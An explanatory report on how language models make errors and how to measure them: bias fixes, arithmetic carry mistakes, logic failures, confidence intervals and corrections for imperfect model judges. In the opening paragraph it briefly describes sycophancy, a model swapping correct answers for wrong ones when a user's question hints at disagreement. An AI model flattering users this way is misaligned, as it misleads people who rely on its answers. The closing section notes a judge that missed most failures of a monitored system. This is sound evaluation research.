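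Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from three other models. But this demonstration didn't score bias or accuracy and, more importantly, didn't include questions the model had answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the follow-up corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes but leads it to replace 12 right answers with wrong ones. Its score would fall to 78, even though the ten corrections would look impressive as examples. This is a real risk because a sycophantic model may treat the question as a hint that the user disagrees. The follow-up seems safer for finding points for a person to check than for automatically replacing the first answer.

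### Averaging over orders and wordings

Position bias has a more dependable remedy, which is to score the answers in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model judge would give one answer 7 points and another 6 on quality alone, but adds 2 points to whichever comes first. With the better answer first, the scores are 9 and 6. With the worse answer first, the better answer gets 7 and the worse gets 8, so the worse answer wins. Averaging gives the better answer 8 and the worse 7, which restores the correct ranking.

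Averaging over both orders works on any task where the options can be swapped, as long as the bonus is the same size in both orders. It works less well if the judge only names a winner. In the example, each answer would win once, and the average would be a tie. When Huang and colleagues showed pairs of answers in both orders, the order decided 30% of GPT-4o-mini's choices, 56% of Llama's and 66% of Qwen's. Averaging Qwen's verdicts would leave about two thirds of the pairs tied.

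Removing position bias also doesn't guarantee that the remaining verdicts are right. A judge biased toward long answers will favor them in both orders. Similarly, averaging over wordings reduces the influence of any one phrase, but not of anything the versions share. If every version of the marketing question mentions 87%, the average will still include the anchor's effect. And if a model rates a project at 4 when the prompt gives the success rate and at 6 when it gives the failure rate, the correct rating may not be 5. Finding out whether averaging improves accuracy requires tests on cases with known answers.

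### Changing the model's internal activations

Developers and users of open models can also intervene inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues recorded these while Llama and Qwen read prompts that encouraged a bias and matching prompts that discouraged it. The average difference between the two gave a direction v, which they then subtracted as the model answered:

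h′ = h − cv

where h is the original activations, h′ is the altered ones and c is the strength of the change. This technique, called activation steering, reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%.

The choice of direction may have contributed little to the reductions. When Huang and colleagues used random directions of the same length, the reductions were statistically indistinguishable from those with the learned directions in all eight comparisons, and slightly larger in three. They acknowledge that any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the score, but still argue that the learned directions have a small advantage. A disturbed model might also give fewer biased answers because it is working less well.

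Huang and colleagues checked accuracy on 25 other tests, but not always at the steering strength that produced the main result. Llama lost less than one point of accuracy on average at a strength of 0.1, but its bias score fell by only 5% to 9% at that strength. The larger reductions needed strengths of 1.6 to 3. Qwen was still steered strongly against judgement biases in these tests, at a strength of 2.2, and its accuracy fell by 19 points on average and by about 50 points on a set of medical questions.

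The reductions carried over to new prompt templates, and a direction learned for one kind of bias worked almost as well on the others. A general disturbance to the model would also produce this pattern, so the transfer may be less useful than it sounds. The directions for Llama and Qwen were nearly unrelated, so each model would need its own directions.

### Why a lower bias score can leave as many errors

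A bias score usually measures the gap between a model's answers to two prompts, and a model can close that gap without becoming more accurate. If a repair costs $100 and a model estimates $80 without an anchor and $100 with a high one, removing the anchor's effect lowers the second estimate to $80 and makes it less accurate. A model that answered $50 every time would show no anchoring but would still be wrong by $50.

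Biases can also cancel out. In GPT-5.6 Luna's answers, a bias against the word "yes" apparently offset a tendency to affirm, so correcting only the first would have made the answers more lopsided. Song and colleagues add that biases often return when the context changes, so even a real improvement may not last once users ask different questions.

The effect of a fix on the error rate also depends on how often the bias causes errors. Suppose that an insurer's model summarises 1,000 letters and gets 50 wrong. Fifty of the 1,000 letters contain a stray figure from another claim, and these figures cause 10 of the errors through anchoring. A new instruction prevents all 10 but spoils 19 summaries of other letters that used to be right, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.9%. A test made up only of letters with stray figures would miss the new errors, so the insurer needs to compare both versions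 on an ordinary sample of its mail.

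## Errors of calculation and logic

A sum has one right answer, regardless of how the model treats risk or how the question is worded. This makes arithmetic mistakes convenient to study, because anyone can check the result and see which digit is wrong.

### Adding long numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the sum of two numbers and nothing else, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without a code tool, every model lost accuracy as the numbers grew, and most made a fair number of mistakes at 20 digits. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and ordinary invoices don't contain 100-digit numbers, so the results are more useful for understanding how errors arise than for predicting how often a current system will make them.

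Two kinds of mistake explain most of the wrong answers. One is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The other is a carrying error when a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. A needless carry gives 39 instead of 29 for 10 + 19, and a missed carry gives 20 instead of 30 for 11 + 19.

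| Model | Share of errors that were misalignments or borderline carries | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Borderline carries |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

Misalignment seems to depend partly on how the software splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits them into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves one or two digits at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. Its accuracy was significantly higher when the length was a multiple of three, so a slightly longer sum could be easier than a shorter one. But the models that appear to split numbers into single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so leftover digits can't be the only cause.

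A misaligned sum is usually wrong from end to end. A borderline carry may spoil a single digit, which is much harder to notice.

### How errors add up

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model for the carries. If a sum contains n borderline carries, and the language model gets each one wrong with probability p regardless of the others, the probability of a correct answer is

(1 − p)^n

If a model gets 1% of borderline carries wrong and its errors are independent, it will get a sum with 20 such carries right about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Roughly a fifth of columns produce a borderline carry, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 20. To get 99% of such sums right, the model could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 borderline carries.

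To test whether the mistakes are independent, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and set p to match each model's overall error rate. They then counted how many carries the model got right before its first mistake. The results were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to get the last borderline carry wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula of this kind did not fit their data. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. In their account, small errors in attention build up over the whole task, and the model picks a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. The accuracy a is then

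a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares the two formulas when both give 82% at 20 steps, which requires an r of 0.00146 in the second one.

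| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 40 | 67% | 35% |
| 80 | 45% | 10% |

If errors accumulate, a model can look almost perfect on short tasks and still fail most long ones. A company that tests a system on two-page statements would then learn little about its accuracy on twenty-page ones.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of the tasks well, but results deviated from it in some cases and it failed completely in one. The two accounts may also be compatible, because Bie and colleagues checked independence at only one number of carries. The chance of a mistake could be the same at every carry within a sum but higher in longer sums.

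Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest why borderline carries are so error-prone. They examined the activations of a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three 10-digit numbers. For each column they calculated a "carry potential" from the columns to its right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. They propose that the model works with a noisy estimate of this number. A little noise won't change the carry at 1.51, but it can easily push 0.99 above 1 or 1.01 below it. A column that adds up to 9 or 10 always has a potential between 0.9 and 1.1, where noise is most likely to change the carry.

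The researchers could often read the correct digit from the model's activations even when the model wrote a wrong one, and they used this to correct some of the answers. This method requires access to the model's internals.

The explanation does not fully apply to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 problems, which they had to answer without intermediate steps. The best model got 60.8% right. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noise model fitted the errors worse than a flat line did. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This effect was weaker in two related models and absent in those from other families.

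Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Someone who only checks whether a total looks about right would miss most errors of that size.

### Everyday calculations

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots 500 practical calculation questions on subjects such as loans, health and physics. In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Newer versions of all five have since come out.

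One question was what $50,000 will grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The answer is 50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)^78 = $53,892.27. Gemini and Grok got it right. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45.

| Kind of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% | A body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9 |
| Calculation | 33.4% | Lottery odds of 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521 |
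| Wrong formula | 13.4% | The wrong formula for the area of a six-pointed star |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% | A puppy's adult weight worked out from an unsuitable rule |
| Wrong input | 4.7% | The current for a whole circuit applied to each of its seven lights |

An answer counted as correct only if it matched every digit displayed by a reference calculator. Accepting every answer with a rounding error would raise the average score from about 54% to about 70%. That would be too generous, because the researchers counted DeepSeek's figure for the deposit as a rounding error. It was $1.82 out, which would be unacceptable in a bank customer's balance.

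Some of the reference answers are also debatable. For example, the calculator predicts a puppy's adult weight by dividing its weight by its age in weeks and multiplying by 52, which is only a rule of thumb. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, the company behind the reference calculators. Their recommendation that models leave arithmetic to a calculator suits the company's interests, but other evidence supports it.

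### What a calculator fixes and what it leaves

Many applications let a model do calculations with a calculator or by running code it writes. When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for running code, it added numbers of every tested length almost perfectly. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or miscopied its result.

On ORCA's figures, a tool that removed every rounding and calculation error would raise the average score from about 54% to about 86%. The chatbots would still get about one question in seven wrong, nearly always because of a wrong formula, assumption or input. For example, if a model treats the 5% annual rate on the deposit as a monthly rate, a calculator will correctly compute a balance of about $120,331 from the wrong rate.

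A calculator also can't detect unit errors, though Herambourg and colleagues recorded practically none. If a model enters a weight of 180 pounds as 180 kilograms for someone 5 feet 3 inches tall, the body mass index comes out at 70.3 instead of 31.9.

Copying errors are easier to prevent. Of the failures examined in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), 132 were slips in simple text procedures, most of them by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Ordinary software can compare the figure in the answer with the tool's output and block the answer if they differ. This check matters most where an agent would pass the figure straight into a payment. Someone who understands the question still needs to check the formula and the inputs.

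### Judging an argument by its conclusion

A well-known logical error, comparable to getting a sum wrong, is accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this belief bias or a content effect. One example is accepting the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, while rejecting the same reasoning when it concludes that mice are insects because both need oxygen. The conclusion about roses is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

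Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments, most of them with two premises and a conclusion. Their bias score is

bias = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

The average was 10.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 scored below 2 points, while the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 46.9.

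The high scores are less informative than they look. Half of the arguments used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers grouped their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. Their totals imply that 58 of the 78 arguments in the conflict group were valid, but only 18 of the 82 in the other group. A model that rejected every argument, whatever its content, would therefore get 26% right in the conflict group and 78% in the other, for a bias score of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted just 16% of the valid arguments, so a tendency to answer "incorrect" probably explains most of its score. The low scores of the best models are more reliable because these models were right about 99% of the time or more.

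A model that accepts every argument will score 80% if four fifths of the arguments are valid, so testers need to report accuracy on valid and invalid arguments separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most models lean towards "yes" or "no" in a way that average accuracy can hide. A test with equal numbers of each kind of argument avoids this problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes one with 960 arguments, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable.

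Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably remove belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accepted the conclusion "No birds are cows" and justified it in its written steps. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which established nothing about birds except that some mammals aren't birds.

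A theorem prover is a program that can check logic as a calculator does sums. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates each sentence into a formula and the prover determines whether the conclusion follows. The prover works only with symbols, so believability can't influence its result. But if the model mistranslates a premise, the prover's result will be correct for the mistranslated argument and may not be for the original.

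A model can also make mistakes by following strict logic. Standard formal logic accepts the argument "You must tell the truth, therefore you must tell the truth or lie", but hardly anyone would accept it in conversation. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on ten patterns of argument with 20 examples each. The four open reasoning models were nearly perfect where formal and everyday logic agree, but gave the everyday answer much less often where the two differ. On arguments like the one about lying, they gave it less than half the time. Conversational models that wrote out their steps often did better.

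Telling the models to use common sense moved their answers only partway toward the everyday ones. The researchers assigned the everyday answers themselves, so some may be disputable. Still, a model that reads a customer's email or a company's refund policy has to use the everyday meaning, and good scores on formal logic don't guarantee that it will.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that has learned from its training text that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to identify Bob's wife. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to the order of words in the training text. In its experiments, models did learn that "husband" and "wife" are inverse relations, and training on both orders largely removed the failure.

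*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change to the training data raised a small model's success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%, which still leaves half of its answers wrong.

Some apparent failures to reverse a statement are the tester's fault. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, Rome is a city, but a city isn't necessarily Rome.

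The problem concerns facts that a model learned in training. If a company fine-tunes a model on a list of clients and their account managers, the model may be able to name a given client's manager but not a given manager's clients. Including the list in the prompt, or having the model search a database, should be safer than relying on what it has memorised.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant sentences

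In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *GSM-Symbolic*, which became a standard reference for the claim that models imitate reasoning instead of doing it. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions. In another test, adding one clause with no bearing on the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. For example, a question of this kind might read: "A baker sells 40 loaves on Friday and 58 on Saturday. Five of Saturday's loaves are slightly small. How many loaves does the baker sell?" The answer is 98, but a model that wrongly subtracts the five small loaves gets 93.

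Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of changed names and numbers on 20 of the original open models. Their statistical method accounted for the versions of each question being related and for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, before any correction for running 20 tests.

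The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers. A model that can calculate the cost of 8 boxes at $12 each might fail at 38 boxes at $47 each because the multiplication is harder, even if it sets up both problems correctly. After controlling for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote a short program instead of calculating the answer themselves, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference.

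These results weaken the original conclusion but don't reverse it. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily be statistically insignificant. Długosz and colleagues also attribute two models' failures to patterns memorised from training. They did not repeat the test of irrelevant clauses, and all their models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) retested the effect of irrelevant text by adding increasing amounts of it to the same 100 problems, and only one of the models tested, GPT-4o mini, collapsed.

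Current models can still miss a changed detail in a familiar puzzle. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 simple questions, which the models answered without tools. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might answer that a kilogram of feathers weighs the same as two kilograms of steel.

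### Long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, made a similar argument about reasoning models. It reported that the models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles passed a certain size. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

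Critics soon replied that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models' output limits allowed. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, and a model that used ten tokens per move would need over 300,000 tokens to list them. Critics also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without any change in the model's ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish a 7-disk puzzle without a mistake in 88% of attempts, a 10-disk puzzle in 36% and a 12-disk puzzle in under 2%, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. Raju and Netrapalli likewise propose that small errors accumulate, rather than that reasoning collapses. They add that models can easily write a program to solve tasks of this kind.

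*LEAD* (2026) uses a test that can help to separate planning errors from execution errors. The prompt includes the best strategy, and the model must write out every move and the resulting position. The researchers can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or chose the right one and lost track of the disks. When an organisation has a long, repetitive job, such as applying the same rule to 10,000 rows, it is usually more practical to have the model write a program and then test the program.

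### Open theorems and easy slips

AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In November 2026 it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues cite a proof of the generalised version in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bolton and colleagues list other results, including a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

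Systems capable of these achievements can still make mistakes on easy tasks, partly because a search for a proof needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, and a proof checker can discard the failures. A system that summarises 500 letters has to get every one right, and no program can check a summary as Lean checks a proof.

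The amount of reasoning a model does also affects how often it makes errors. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in groups of four similar ones and calculated how often a model would get all four right in four attempts each. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon did this for 97.5% of the groups at high reasoning effort but only 55.1% at low effort. So a model that can prove a theorem after hours of work may still make mistakes in a quick reply.

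How hard a task is for people also poorly predicts how hard it is for models. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. Misread images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its vision score by only about 3 points.

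The failure rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of them correctly on a single attempt. An insurer that receives typed letters risks fewer errors from such a model than one that receives photographs of damaged cars and handwritten forms, even if a person would find the photographs easier.

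## Estimating an error rate from a test

If a model reads typed letters well and photographs badly, its error rate depends on the mix of the two. An insurer therefore has to test the model on a sample of its own mail, then estimate how far the error rate on a few hundred letters might be from the rate for all its mail.

### Choosing what to test

In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published draft guidance on automated tests of language models (AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, but NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft by early December. In July, institutes from nine countries and the European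 Union completed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which still links to the January version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which NIST opened for comment in November, is a separate draft on a different kind of test.

The insurer first has to define an error. Two members of staff could disagree about whether a summary "misstates the claim" if it gives the right amount but leaves out a second driver. The International Network advises testers to write a precise definition, say what it excludes, and measure its parts separately, so the insurer might count wrong amounts and omissions as two kinds of error. Some uses have opposite kinds of error. An employer who screens applicants can reject strong candidates or let weak ones through, and a single error rate would not show how often each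 happens.

The next step is to draw a random sample from the letters the system will handle, preferably from a whole year, because burst pipes in winter and car accidents in summer lead to different letters. Suppose that 90% of the letters are typed, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are handwritten, with an error rate of 15%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 8%. The insurer can still include extra handwritten letters to measure that group more precisely, as long as it then weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the mail. The test should also use the same prompt, software and settings as the real application.

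### How far off the result could be

Suppose that a model answers 900 of 1,000 independent questions correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here that is 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000), or 88.1% to 91.9%. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the width takes four times as many questions.

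The insurer whose limit is 2 errors in 100 found 5 in 100. If its staff checked only 100 letters, that result does not establish that the system's true error rate is over the limit. The formula above is unreliable for such small counts, but an exact method gives an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, which includes the limit. A system with a true error rate of exactly 2% would produce five or more errors in about one in twenty samples of 100 letters. If the staff had found 50 errors in 1,000 letters, the interval would be 3.6% to 6.4%, and the system would clearly be over the limit.

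### When a test finds no errors

With no errors at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate could be before a clean result became unlikely. If the error rate is e, the probability of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − e)^n. After 300 trials without an error, the 95% upper limit is the e for which this probability is 5%, which is about 1%. (A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, would reach 1.2%.)

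The same calculation gives the number of trials a test needs. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors is 5.004% in 298 trials and 4.95% in 299, so the insurer needs 299 error-free trials to show a rate below 1% at this level of confidence. If one error occurs, the insurer needs considerably more trials.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
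|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The smallest test takes the least work, but it will reject many good systems. A model with a true error rate of 1% is well within the insurer's limit of 2%, but it would get through 149 letters without an error only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors would pass such a model more often. The insurer should decide on the number of letters and the permitted number of errors beforehand. If it keeps adding letters until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

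### A fixed test and the questions it stands for

All these intervals treat the questions as a sample from a larger population, but sometimes a tester wants to know only how a model performs on the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

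If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 900 of 1,000 right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, and running the test again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 1,000 questions of the same kind might include more that it can't answer. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for the choice of questions as well as variation between runs.

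NIST's *New Report* tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, a buyer could not conclude that the model that did better on the benchmark would also do better on similar questions.

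Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, which an insurer's letters usually are not.

### Why repeated runs are not new questions

Running every letter ten times produces ten times as many outputs but, as with Kraishan's scenarios, not ten times as many independent observations. For n letters with k runs each, the variance of the average accuracy is

B/n + W/(nk)

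where B is the variance between letters in the model's chance of getting them right, and W is the average variance between runs of the same letter. More runs shrink only the second term. For benchmark accuracy the first term drops out, because the letters are fixed.

In the following example, the accuracy is 90% and B and W are each 0.045. The margins are half the width of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

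| Test | Outputs to grade | Margin for these letters | Margin for all such letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters, one run each | 100 | ±4.2 | ±5.9 |
| 100 letters, ten runs each | 1,000 | ±1.3 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 letters, one run each | 1,000 | ±1.3 | ±1.9 |

Someone who treated the second test as 1,000 independent trials would report a margin of 1.9 points when the right figure is 4.4. Even unlimited runs on the same letters would reduce the margin only to 4.2. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary, but an insurer that can grade 1,000 summaries should normally use 1,000 different letters.

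Different inputs can be related too, such as several letters about one flood. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviewers' comments on 82 scientific papers. Comments on the same paper are likely to resemble each other, so the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments. The insurer could likewise resample whole floods instead of single letters.

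### What mixed models add

A simple average treats a wrong answer to an easy question like a wrong answer to a hard one. The Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse exams, separates the ability of whoever answers from the difficulty of the question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability of a right answer. A language model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0, 73% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 3. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, use the formula to save money. Once they have estimated how difficult each question is, they give each model the questions that reveal most about its ability, so it needs far fewer of them.

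Keller and colleagues use a related method, the generalized linear mixed model. It treats the difficulties of the test questions as draws from a wider population, which makes it possible to estimate generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same accuracies as a simple average, but with narrower intervals. Averaging several runs of each question also narrowed the intervals, but by less. Part of the mixed model's gain presumably comes from analysing all the answers together, so that each question's difficulty is estimated from more than one language model's attempts.

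The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow. NIST notes that the method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

Mixed models also show where the uncertainty comes from. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid, a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. Their answers to each table question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between table questions. Extra runs would therefore narrow the interval less for the tables than for the arguments. Mixed models also estimate how difficult questions are for the language models. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest, and the question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty.

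### Correcting for an imperfect judge

People can grade 100 summaries in a day or two, but many organisations use a model judge for larger tests. The judge's mistakes, including any caused by a preference for long answers or for its own style, then affect the measured error rate. Sensitivity, the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it fails, measure how often it makes these mistakes.

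The observed pass rate combines right answers that the judge passes with wrong answers that it misses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets this out as

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

and solves it for the true pass rate:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for use with diagnostic tests. Suppose that a judge passes 90% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The true pass rate is

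(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.75 = 93.3%

Out of 1,000 answers, 933 are right and 67 are wrong. The judge passes 900 answers, of which about 887 are right and 13 are wrong. Nearly half of the 100 answers it fails are right.

The raw score was too low in this case, but it can also be too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction depends on whether the true pass rate is above or below

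(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

This judge underrates models that are right more than 80% of the time and overrates those that are right less often, so it makes good and bad models look more alike than they are.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which have to come from answers that people have graded as well. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

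[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ right answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong ones. If the judge in the example graded 1,000 answers, and people had checked it on 100 right and 100 wrong ones, the interval for θ with Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustment would run from about 88% to 100%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity. An insurer with a 2% limit on errors could not tell from this result whether the limit was met, since the true error rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 12%.

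Grading 200 random answers by hand and ignoring the judge would have given a smaller margin, about 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out which combinations of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity make a judge worth using. They also suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then grading more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most, which in this example is right answers.

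The correction is more attractive when the judge is very accurate or when one hand-graded set can be used for many comparisons. The study of scientific reviewers, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the researchers applied these figures to 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that this assumes both figures stay the same across the whole set.

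That assumption can easily fail. The hand-graded set can have a different proportion of wrong answers from the test, because right and wrong answers are counted separately, but it needs the same sorts of wrong answers. A judge that catches wrong amounts but misses omissions will have a lower specificity on a model that mostly omits things. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that the figures can be reused for another model only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both.

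It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so a change of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. The formula can also give impossible answers. With the first judge, an observed pass rate of 97% would give a corrected rate of 102.7%, a sign that chance or a wrong estimate of the judge's accuracy has distorted the result.

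*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored a commercial system that carried out customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If it also caught a fifth of individual failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5% after 300 conversations without a warning. The paper treats its corrections as rough illustrations because it had not measured how often the judge raised false alarms. The corrections aren't needed for its main point, which is that a measured failure rate near zero isn't reassuring until people have checked what the judge misses.

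### Faults that a larger sample cannot fix

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for faults in the test itself. If the test is faulty, a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

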